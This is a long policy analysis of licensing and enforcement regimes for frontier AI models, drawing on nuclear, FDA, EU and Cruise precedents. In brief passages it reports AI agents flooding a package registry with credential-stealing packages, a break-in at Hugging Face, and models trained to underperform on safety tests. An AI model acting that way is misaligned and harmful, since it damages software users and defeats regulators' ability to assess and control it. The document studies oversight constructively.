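Deemed compliance is most clearly useful where it removes duplication. From January, a developer that loses control of a model could have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes New York's deadline as one more unique state standard. A single federal report, with copies to the states, would give officials the same information and free the developer's staff to deal with the incident.

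The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, similarly objected that SB 813 and a companion law on registering auditors create a California-only regime while national and international standards are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the state to align its criteria with existing ones where practicable, and to accept audits that companies commissioned under substantially similar requirements. Mondaq notes that acceptance would not be automatic.

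Deeming also gives developers certainty. A developer can check whether it has run the tests in a standard, but it can't be sure what a judge will consider "reasonable measures". Deeming draws on outside expertise too, as the verifiers' plans in the FRONTIER Act do.

These advantages disappear if the standard is weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that SB 53 holds developers to their own commitments without a systematic way to verify that they keep them. The attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. If another state deemed compliance with SB 53 sufficient, as SB 3444 would allow, a developer's own framework could define its duties there too.

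Companies also help to write the standards. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside AI safety experts. Leaving the engineers out would probably produce tests that don't work. But they have an interest in a standard that their own models already pass, and competitors may agree on such a standard more readily than on anything else. The state can reduce this risk by letting outsiders propose tests and by making the final decision itself.

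Competition among verifiers could lower standards further, because the developer chooses and pays its verifier. Fathom, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of that bill, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods and that the government can revoke the licences of those whose work fails. The bill forbids making payment depend on the result of an assessment, but a developer can still switch verifiers the following year. With so few frontier developers, a verifier that loses one client could lose a large part of its income. Assigning verifiers to developers, or fixing their contracts for several years, would remove most of this pressure.

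Testing a model independently can also be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the company's agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. A verifier that cannot afford to test a model without the developer's help has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if its fee is fixed.

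A regulator can reduce these risks by strengthening a standard's legal effect gradually. It could first treat compliance with a new standard only as evidence, and have its own staff repeat some of the verifiers' tests. If the staff found little that the verifiers had missed, the regulator could adopt a rebuttable presumption for the risks the standard covers. A conclusive rule is best kept for formats and duplicate reports, where a mistake in the standard is unlikely to hurt anyone.

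## Enforcement discretion

Enforcement discretion is the regulator's freedom to decide whether, when and how to act on a developer's breach of a licence condition. The regulator has to make this decision even when the breach is so plain that no rule of substantial or deemed compliance excuses it.

Enforcement discretion differs from a regulator's discretion over licensing and over terms, and from its power to grant waivers. Suppose a licence requires a developer to test every three months whether its model can help with biological weapons. The regulator used discretion over licensing when it granted the licence, and discretion over terms when it chose three months instead of six. If the developer asks for an extra month and the regulator formally agrees, that is a waiver, and a test in the fourth month is lawful. If the regulator instead notices that the test is late and does nothing, it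 is using enforcement discretion, and the developer is still in breach. Another administration, or anyone else with power to enforce the condition, could still sue the developer. US law generally allows five years to sue for a civil penalty.

### Heckler v. Chaney

US courts rarely make an agency enforce the law. In the leading case, prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration to act. They said that the agency had approved the drugs for medicine but not for executions, and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. The agency refused. It doubted that it had jurisdiction, and added that it generally acted in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

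In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The court reasoned that an agency has to weigh whether a breach occurred, whether it would win, and whether its staff would do more good on another case, and that it knows more about these questions than a judge does. It added that an agency that doesn't act isn't using its power against anyone's liberty or property. Finally, the court compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges, which judges have long left to the executive.

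The presumption does not hold if Congress has told the agency how to use its enforcement powers. The court's example was a labour law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about an election and, on finding probable cause, "shall" sue. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski*, the court had allowed review of the Secretary's refusal to sue because that law set out when he had to act. The drug law also provided that offenders "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but the court did not read this as an order to prosecute everyone, because many criminal statutes use the same phrase.

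The court did not decide whether judges could review a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that the agency had abdicated its duties. Justice Brennan added that the ruling did not cover an agency that refuses to enforce a regulation still in effect. Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption against review. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce while deferring to agencies that were really choosing among priorities.

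The law on enforcement discretion is still unsettled. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), a law review article, notes that the Supreme Court has called prosecutorial discretion "absolute" but has also indicated that agencies cannot simply disregard their statutory duties. It also notes that the court strictly limits standing, which requires a person who sues to have suffered a concrete injury. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states sued, alleging that federal officials were not arresting immigrants whom the statute said they "shall" arrest, and the court held that the states lacked standing. Mandatory wording therefore achieves little unless someone has standing to enforce it.

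### "Shall" and "may" in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, still pending in Congress, mostly leaves enforcement to officials' discretion. Under the July text filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that breaks the reporting rules "shall be subject to" a civil penalty, but the Attorney General "may" sue to collect it. After *Heckler*, that wording exposes developers to the penalty but leaves the Attorney General free not to sue.

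The bill is stricter about the private verifiers, because certain findings "require" the Under Secretary of Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence. After finding that a verifier had lost its independence, the Under Secretary could not lawfully let it keep its licence, and a rival verifier might have standing to complain. But the bill does not make the Under Secretary investigate complaints, as the labour law did, so an official who didn't want to revoke a licence could avoid making the finding. The severity of the rule may encourage this. If a late report leads automatically to revocation, officials will have reason to overlook late reports. Another clause calls for rules on when a verifier must take corrective action, and the Under Secretary could reduce the problem by using it to create a milder response.

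Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce "may" issue an emergency order suspending a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but "shall" rescind the order once the danger has passed. Read literally, this wording would let a Secretary find in writing that a model threatened many lives and still leave it running. The developer could challenge a final order in court, but the people at risk would have very little chance of challenging a failure to issue one. Verifiers must refer imminent dangers to the Secretary, but only "for consideration", and the bill sets no deadline for a reply. The sponsors could keep the "may" and still require a written decision within, say, a week of each referral.

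### From a warning to revocation

Regulators seldom choose only between doing nothing and closing a business.

| Tool | What the regulator does | Where that leaves the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Tells one company in advance that staff will not pursue a planned step | Fairly safe from that regulator, but not from other enforcers |
| Published enforcement policy | Tells everyone which breaches it will pursue, and how hard | Able to predict the response, but rarely able to hold the regulator to it in court |
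| Warning | Records a breach and asks for a correction | In breach, with no penalty so far |
| Cure notice | Sets a deadline for fixing the breach | Free of the penalty if it meets the deadline |
| Graded penalty | Seeks a fine that rises with severity, duration or intent | Still operating |
| Suspension | Stops all or part of the activity for a time | Closed, wholly or partly, but able to return |
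| Revocation | Ends the licence | Closed unless it obtains a new licence |

No-action letters are best known from US securities regulation. They would suit a developer whose licence names version 3 of a filter when version 4 is clearly better. Staff could promise not to object to the switch while the regulator amended the licence.

The US Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it suspends or revokes the licence. The agency can skip this step if the breach was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An AI regulator would probably want to use the safety exception in most serious cases, so it would help if Congress defined when it applies.

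### How the nuclear regulator limits its own discretion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other users of nuclear material, has had a published enforcement policy since 1980. The latest revision took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026).

The policy grades breaches from level I, the worst, to level IV. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, Crowell (2025), one of the agency's commissioners, approved the draft revision of the policy and attached a marked-up copy. The copy's examples for the top three levels depend on whether a safety system failed when needed and, if it did not, on how long it was out of order. This approach would suit a hypothetical rule that developers must be able to shut down their models.

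| Level | Nuclear example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| I | A safety system fails when called on in a serious event | Staff try to stop a model that is attacking outside systems, and the shutdown control does not work |
| II | The system could not have worked for an extended period | A drill shows that the control has been broken for two months |
| III | The system could not have worked for a relatively short period | A drill shows that yesterday's update broke the control |
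| IV | The breach is more than minor but had little or no potential to cause harm | The control works, but the developer skipped a monthly drill |

Minor breaches fall below level IV. The licence holder must correct them, but they do not warrant enforcement action. A breach stops being minor if the licence holder wilfully refuses to correct it. Intent also matters at the other levels, and the draft typically puts a wilful breach at level III or above.

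Under the draft policy, the NRC will not normally cite a company for failing to report something it did not know about, but it will normally cite one that knew the facts and did not realise it had to report them. This gives companies a reason to learn what they must report, but the policy needs other rules to stop them from deliberately avoiding the facts.

A separate chapter lists the situations in which staff may be more lenient, such as old design faults and breaches found during long shutdowns. The NRC can also issue a notice of enforcement discretion, which lets a reactor depart briefly from a licence term when strict compliance would do no good, for instance because it would force a needless shutdown. NRC's *Enforcement Policy* (2025) gives a dated list of the interim policies under which the agency has relaxed enforcement on particular subjects.

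The written policy has not stopped the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from acting. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts 71 escalated, or more serious, enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024. These totals don't show whether the agency picked the right cases. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that changes made in 1995 had made enforcement more predictable and consistent, but they were assessing their own programme.

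The policy also gives outsiders little to use in court. In a case described in a U.S. Department of Justice brief, people challenged the agency's refusal to take enforcement action. The appeal court found no standards in the Atomic Energy Act or the agency's regulations that would overcome *Heckler*, and rejected the claim that the agency had abdicated its responsibilities. The policy limits staff mainly because their superiors and the public can see when they depart from it.

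Those superiors can also use it to relax the law. In one memorandum the NRC relied on the policy's clause about "special circumstances" to stop citing reactor operators for past or future violations of certain reporting rules while it worked on changing them. Its staff had concluded that dropping some non-emergency reports would save money without affecting safety. They may well be right, but when an agency stops enforcing a rule before repealing it, the public can comment only after the rule has lost its effect. This is close to the case that Justice Brennan thought *Heckler* did not cover.

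The process would also need to be faster for AI. The NRC invited comments on its latest revision in December 2020, more than five years before the revision took effect.

### The EU's first months with enforcement powers

Only the European Commission can enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them in the first year. The Commission said that if companies signed its code of practice but did not carry out every commitment immediately, it would assume good faith and help them rather than treat them as having broken their commitments.

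Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission started with requests for information in late August. These are a mild step, although a developer can be fined just for sending misleading answers. No fine for a breach seems to have followed so far, but after only four months that is weak evidence of leniency. If a developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding and close the matter. The US Commerce Department could not do this with the promises it accepted from Anthropic in June.

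Companies that follow the code still get gentler treatment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, reports that the Commission will focus on monitoring whether signatories follow the code, and will give them "increased trust". This lets the Commission reserve its staff for the companies it knows least about, but it also makes the Commission depend on what signatories tell it.

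OpenAI, a signatory, told the Commission about the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It may not have had to, because the Act defines a serious incident by results such as death or serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but they do not bind companies or courts.

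LawAI suggests that the Commission could treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor rather than punish them. Aviation has a stronger version, in which people who report incidents are protected from sanctions. The idea is sensible because a regulator can't exercise discretion over a breach it never hears about. But the protection should not extend to deliberate breaches, or a developer could break a rule on purpose and escape the fine by reporting it.

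### California suspends Cruise

The clearest case of a regulator stopping an AI system deployed under a licence is that of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from two state bodies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether the cars could drive without a person inside, and the Public Utilities Commission decided whether they could carry passengers.

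The DMV had already used a milder sanction. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On the night of 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV says that Cruise showed them video only up to the first stop, that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and that it received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video.

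On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect and no end date. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission suspended the permit it had issued the same day. The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. It let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so the company could keep working on the fault.

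A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it. The firm blamed bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no plan to deceive officials.

By then Cruise had stopped its driverless cars across the country and recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive had resigned, and it had cut about a quarter of its staff. It later paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. These payments totalled about $2.1 million, a very small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits did far more damage. General Motors stopped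 funding the taxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never resumed driverless service in California.

Cruise was also losing a great deal of money, so the suspension alone does not explain its failure. The case shows that a regulator can stop an AI service quickly if it already has the power to do so and the company has to bring it the evidence. San Francisco could do without Cruise, however, because Waymo, its main competitor, kept its permits and people could still take ordinary taxis. Thousands of businesses may build a frontier model into their own products, and a suspension would disrupt their staff's work within minutes.

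### Giving others the power to act

If one official won't enforce a condition, another might. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and then sue developers for penalties or an injunction. They would normally have to send the federal Attorney General the complaint before filing it.

However, the federal government could still block state lawsuits. If the Attorney General has already sued a developer, no state can sue that developer over the same violations while the case is open. If a state sues first, a later federal case puts the overlapping part of the state's case on hold. The state can resume that part if the federal case ends without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue it, agree a small penalty, and have the court approve the deal as a final judgment. The sponsors could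 prevent this by letting states object to a settlement before a judge approves it. States would also have no power to issue an emergency order or revoke a verifier's licence.

Having several enforcers may also make a developer less open with all of them, because it could agree a repair plan with Washington and still be sued in another state over the same fault.

Requiring the Secretary to publish reasons is a less burdensome check. The bill makes the Secretary publish final emergency orders, renewals and rescissions, and report to Congress twice a year on how the Secretary has used the power. It does not require the Secretary to account for decisions not to use it, so the public might never know if a verifier referred a dangerous model and the Secretary did nothing. Reasons can also have legal effect. An official who wrote that the department lacked jurisdiction would be relying on one of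 the grounds that *Heckler* left open to review. The Secretary would sometimes need to delay publication to avoid revealing an unrepaired weakness.

An agency's choice not to act does not stop people with standing from suing, as Dowd notes in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*. But the FRONTIER Act gives injured people no right to sue a developer for breaking it, so they would have to rely on other laws, such as negligence. Private suits are also a poor fit for catastrophic risks, because hardly anyone has an injury to sue over before the catastrophe happens.

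### Licences that run out

If a licence expires after a year, the developer has to justify keeping it, whereas otherwise the regulator would have to justify revoking it. The licence also lapses if the regulator does nothing.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to renew their disclosure statements every year, but that would be mostly paperwork. The bill sets no expiry date for a verifier's licence, where one would be more useful.

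Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the licence stays in force past its expiry date until the agency decides. This keeps businesses from having to close because the agency is slow, but it also lets a developer that deserves to lose its licence keep it during the delay, unless Congress writes a different rule.

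*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcing licence expiry in the chips that run AI. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each chip and a second processor that monitors and controls the data going in and out. The second processor could block computations above a set size unless it held an unexpired licence. It could also block the chip if the owner did not install updates regularly, for example every three months. A regulator could then stop a developer just by withholding the next licence.

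Nobody has built a production version. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of the idea is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. A chip can count operations much more easily than it can test whether a model would help a terrorist. They concede that nobody yet knows how to make automatic tests reliable when developers train a model to do badly on them.

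Hardware would also remove the protection that US law provides. If the regulator's staff were on strike or its signing system failed, a chip programmed to stop on 1 March would still stop that day, even if a hospital was using it. To avoid this, the chips would need to accept short extensions while an application was pending. Officials would still choose whom to renew, so the scheme would make their discretion more powerful without making it fairer.

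### How much discretion to allow

Enforcement discretion is useful because no regulator has enough staff to pursue every breach and the science of AI safety is uncertain. A licence condition that once seemed vital may turn out within months to test for the wrong thing, and punishing developers for breaking it would waste effort. Developers are also more likely to admit a fault if they think officials will consider how it happened before deciding on a penalty.

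These arguments support letting the regulator choose its response more than they support keeping the choice secret. An official who hopes to work for a developer can do it a favour by not opening a case, and an official who dislikes a company can just as easily single it out for a minor breach. The nuclear regulator takes 71 serious actions a year, enough for outsiders to compare how it treats different companies. An AI regulator might take two or three, each unlike the others, so written reasons would be more important.

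Having few developers also makes the largest threat less believable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer gains $30 million by launching without a required test. Revocation would cost it $20 billion, but so many customers depend on the model that the regulator would use this power in only one such case in 1,000. The expected penalty is

0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million,

so the launch still pays. A fine of $100 million that the regulator imposes half the time has an expected cost of

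0.5 × $100 million = $50 million,

which is enough to deter it.

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines are too small to pressure the largest companies to comply. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, and the maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1 million a day. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, but the bill's partial restrictions are available only for an imminent catastrophe. A licensing regulator would need similar powers for ordinary breaches, such as the power to stop a developer from taking new customers or to switch off one dangerous feature while existing users carry on working.

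## Licence terms for software that keeps changing

A regulator can enforce a licence only if it knows which system the licence covers. That is easy for a drug, whose formula stays the same for years, but a chatbot can keep its name while the developer changes almost everything that determines how it behaves.

### What the licence covers

A hosted model's answers depend mainly on its weights, but four other things also affect them. The developer adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, to every conversation. Safety classifiers block some requests and answers. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send messages. The developer also limits how much computing the model can use on each answer.

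In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised and said that a change to the code around the bot had brought back some old instructions. It said the cause was independent of the underlying language model and the faulty code had been live for 16 hours. Under a licence that covered only the model's weights, xAI would not have had to report the change.

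The computing limit also matters. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which sets puzzle tests for AI, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of the puzzles at one setting and 87.5% at another that used about 172 times as much computing. A regulator that had tested only the lower setting would have underestimated what the same weights could do.

A licence should therefore cover the whole configuration. Mark and Scher point to aircraft, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a design together with all its parts. A licence for a model could include a schedule listing the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers and their settings, the tools, and the maximum amount of computation per answer. The schedule could identify the weights by a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

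The longer the schedule, the more often the developer will change something on it. A developer may edit its system prompt every week. If every edit needed approval, the developer would put off small fixes, and officials would spend time reviewing edits as minor as punctuation. The licence therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes need approval.

### Five releases in 266 days

Even the changes that get a new name are frequent. The dates below for OpenAI's main releases come from launch reports and the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

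| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

The average gap is about 53 days, and every gap is shorter than the 90-day review in the lapsed 2024 Senate bill. Dating GPT-5.6 from its limited launch on 26 June would make the last two gaps 64 and 69 days, both still under 90. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.2 on the day it was ready and the review had taken the full 90 days, officials would have finished on 11 March, six days after the company was ready to release GPT-5.4.

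A 90-day review would still be possible. With enough staff to review several models at once, every release would come 90 days later and the pace would stay the same. But if one team reviewed the models one at a time, the queue would grow with each release. GPT-6 Astra, the sixth model, would have joined the queue 266 days after the first submission. The team would have finished reviewing it on day 540, 274 days after it was submitted.

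Successive models from one company often have much in common, so a regulator could save time by reviewing only the differences. To do that safely, it needs to know which differences can make a model more dangerous.

### Three tests for a change

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require a new public report for a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A licensing statute could use the same definition to decide when a developer needs new approval.

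The definition is partly circular, because a developer has to know something about the risk to tell whether it needs assessing. A large developer would make that judgement first, using a process described in its own framework. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria. For very large developers, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification.

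It is also unclear whether retraining counts as a "substantial modification". The definition of that term covers changes in how a model is deployed, whereas training changes the model itself. But the bill's definition of a frontier model refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that fine-tuning is one kind of substantial modification. A retrained model might instead count as "new", which the bill does not define. The Under Secretary's criteria should settle this.

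Under EU guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. Crossing the one-third threshold creates a general presumption that they have. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a company that cannot determine or estimate the original compute uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

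However, the one-third test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that anything this developer does after the main training run, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The test determines which company is responsible. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that a company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold takes on all the duties for such models, while its documentation and copyright duties cover only what it changed. Using the one-third threshold in a licence to trigger reviews of the developer's own updates would therefore be a mistake.

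Under a capability test, the licence might require new approval if a change raises the system's success rate on a set of dangerous tasks to more than one percentage point above the approved version's.

Suppose a developer trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and now plans four changes:

- a fine-tune on biology papers that uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1% of the original compute;
- a new tool that lets the model place orders with laboratory suppliers;
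- a looser classifier, which used to stop 99% of dangerous requests and now stops 95%, but blocks fewer harmless ones;
- an urgent patch that blocks a jailbreak someone published this morning.

| Change | FRONTIER Act definition | One-third test, if it applied to the developer | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Unclear | No new approval | Approval if the score rises enough |
| New tool | Approval if the risk needs assessing | No new approval | Approval if the score rises enough with the tool switched on |
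| Looser classifier | Probably approval | No new approval | Approval if the score rises enough with the classifier in place |
| Urgent patch | Probably no approval | No new approval | No approval, but the developer must run the test first |

None of these changes meets the one-third test. The fine-tune would have to be more than 33 times as large to reach the threshold, and the other changes need little or no training of the model itself. Compute is a reasonable guide to how much work went into a change, but a small amount of training on the right data can add a dangerous skill.

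The FRONTIER Act's definition handles the new tool best, because "adding a new feature" is one of its examples. All of its examples involve adding something, but removing a safeguard can be just as dangerous. Here, it would raise the share of dangerous requests that get through from 1% to 5%. The Under Secretary could cover such changes by naming weaker safeguards in the criteria.

Only the capability test measures what a regulator cares about, but it has to cover the complete system, because testing the model alone would show no difference after the developer loosened the classifier. The test also needs many attempts. If the true success rate is 2% both before and after a change, and testers make 500 attempts on each version, the new version will score more than one percentage point higher by chance about one time in ten. With 5,000 attempts on each, this would happen less than one time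 in 1,000.

An urgent patch should not have to wait for reporting or approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish its report at the same time as the change, so the delay would be small. A licence that required prior approval would leave a known flaw unfixed while officials reviewed the patch.

A workable rule would combine the two better tests. Some changes, such as a powerful new tool or a weaker safeguard, would always need review. For the rest, the developer would need approval only if the complete system did worse than the approved version.

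### Agreeing the changes in advance

US medical-device law already allows pre-authorised change plans. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve what the statute calls a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. This mainly helps manufacturers that expect to retrain their software, such as a program that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke.

The procedure works like this:

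1. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, for example retraining the program on images from a new type of scanner.
2. It sets out how it will make each change: which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the program, what score the new version must reach, and how it will tell users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
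5. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make a listed change, run the agreed tests and release the new version without applying again.

If the new version fails a test, the plan does not cover its release. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

The law also guards against gradual drift away from the device that the FDA reviewed. Many devices reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. The maker must compare the new device with the version of the existing device that the FDA authorised, not a version later changed under a plan.

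The FDA asks makers to limit a plan to specific changes they can test. That is easier for a program with one job than for a general-purpose model. A stroke detector's maker can list the scanners it expects to support next year, but a frontier developer often does not know what a new round of training will produce. Such a plan therefore suits prompt edits, new classifiers and modest retraining much better than it suits the next major model.

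### The nuclear rule

US nuclear operators have more freedom because they do not have to predict their changes. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 gives them criteria to apply when a change comes up. It lets a licence holder change its plant or procedures, and run tests that its safety report does not describe, without the NRC's prior approval (Federal Register, 1999).

The operator first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are part of the licence itself. If so, it needs an amendment. The text in eCFR then requires the operator to compare the change with a list of criteria and to seek an amendment if any of them is met. The operator must ask whether the change would:

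- increase the frequency of an accident already covered in the safety report by more than a minimal amount;
- do the same for the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions;
- increase the consequences of such an accident by more than a minimal amount;
- do the same for the consequences of such a malfunction;
- make a new type of accident possible;
- make possible a malfunction with a different result from those in the report;
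- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from a calculation method that the report used to show that the plant is safe.

If every answer is no, the operator can go ahead. It must keep a written record of its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The corresponding rule for a nuclear waste repository, in FindLaw's *§ 10.60.44 Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires reports at least yearly, with a summary of the safety evaluation of each change. At OpenAI's recent pace, a company reporting every 24 months could release 13 new models between reports, so an AI regulator would want a summary every month.

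The words "more than a minimal" come from a revision in 1999. Before that, an operator needed approval for any change that might increase the probability of an accident, even trivially. In *Plans for Final Rule*, Travers (1999) told the commissioners that the staff wanted to clarify which changes an operator had to evaluate and which needed approval. An AI licence equivalent to the old wording would forbid any rise in a risk score, and a developer could breach it by chance.

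When a change needs approval, the NRC applies the same considerations as for a first licence, where relevant, under eCFR's *§ 50.92 Issuance of amendment*.

This approach is weak because the operator judges its own change. In 2010 and 2011 Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant. It used 50.59 for most of the design changes and sought licence amendments only for a few related points. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in the company's evaluation. A fuller review might not have caught the design fault, but a company that has already paid for a change has a strong reason to find that the change meets the criteria.

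An AI developer would face the same temptation, with less information to guide it. A reactor's safety report describes the accidents that engineers expect, but an AI developer has no comparable list to check when it has to say whether a new tool makes "a new type of accident" possible.

### A change plan for a frontier model

The two designs complement each other because the medical plan sets the tests in advance and the nuclear criteria cover unlisted changes. A short plan for a hosted model, with illustrative numbers, might read as follows.

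1. **Approved version.** This licence covers the configuration in the schedule. The regulator keeps a working copy of it for comparison.
2. **Free changes.** The developer may change the system prompt, the appearance of the service and its speed without notice, if the complete system still passes the tests in paragraph 5.
3. **Changes with notice.** The developer may retrain the model with up to 5% of the original compute, or replace a classifier, if it sends the test results to the regulator on the day of release.
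4. **Changes that need approval.** The developer must wait for approval before it releases the weights, adds a tool that can spend money or control outside systems, more than doubles the computing allowed per answer, or lets a classifier stop fewer dangerous requests than the approved version did.
5. **Tests.** The developer tests the complete system, with every tool switched on and at the highest computing limit. The success rate on each set of dangerous tasks may not be more than one percentage point above that of the approved version. If a change creates a danger that the tests do not cover, it needs approval.
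6. **Urgent patches.** The developer may at once install a change whose only purpose is to block dangerous use. It tells the regulator within 24 hours and runs the tests within seven days.
7. **Going back.** The developer keeps the previous version ready for 30 days, and restores it if a change fails a test after release.
8. **Expiry.** The plan ends after 12 months, or sooner if the developer replaces the model with one from a new training run.

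Paragraph 5 requires the developer to compare each change with the approved version because small increases add up. Suppose each monthly update raises the success rate by 0.8 points. If the developer compared each update only with the previous one, every update would pass, and the rate would be eight points higher after ten months. The second update fails when compared with the approved version, because the rate has risen by 1.6 points.

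Under this plan, the developer must give notice of the fine-tune on biology papers if it passes the tests and get approval if it doesn't. The laboratory tool and the looser classifier both need approval. The patch goes in immediately, but the developer still has to test it afterwards because patches can have side effects. Anthropic found, for example, that its new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless programming requests.

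The tests are the least reliable part. Relying on them gives a developer a reason to train its model to do well on them, so the regulator should keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. It could also check a few of the "free" changes itself each month.

### SpaceX and the changes that could not wait

If approvals take too long, a company may go ahead without them. In September 2024 the FAA proposed to fine SpaceX $633,009 for alleged breaches of its launch licences in the summer of 2023.

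In the first case, SpaceX asked in May 2023 to revise its communications plan at Cape Canaveral so that it could use a new control room and drop the readiness check held two hours before launch. According to the FAA, SpaceX made both changes for a launch on 18 June without approval for either. The agency proposed a fine of $350,000. In July SpaceX asked to revise its explosives plan at the Kennedy Space Center, where it had built a new store of rocket fuel. The FAA says SpaceX used the store for a launch on 28 July, again without approval, and proposed a fine of $283,009.

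SpaceX rejected the findings in a letter to leaders in Congress. It called the changes minor and said that the FAA had too few resources to review licences in time and was spending them on matters unrelated to public safety. Musk threatened to sue. The FAA's chief counsel replied that safety guided everything the agency did. Michael Whitaker, the head of the FAA, told a House subcommittee that fines were the agency's only tool for making companies comply with safety requirements. When asked about the slow approval of Starship, another SpaceX rocket, he said that the company had failed to send an updated study of sonic booms.

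Both sides could be partly right. Seven weeks is a long time to wait for permission to use a different room, but a company can also cause a delay by sending incomplete data. Either way, the proposed fines were too small to make waiting worthwhile. Each was about half of one per cent of the list price of a Falcon 9 launch, which was about $70 million.

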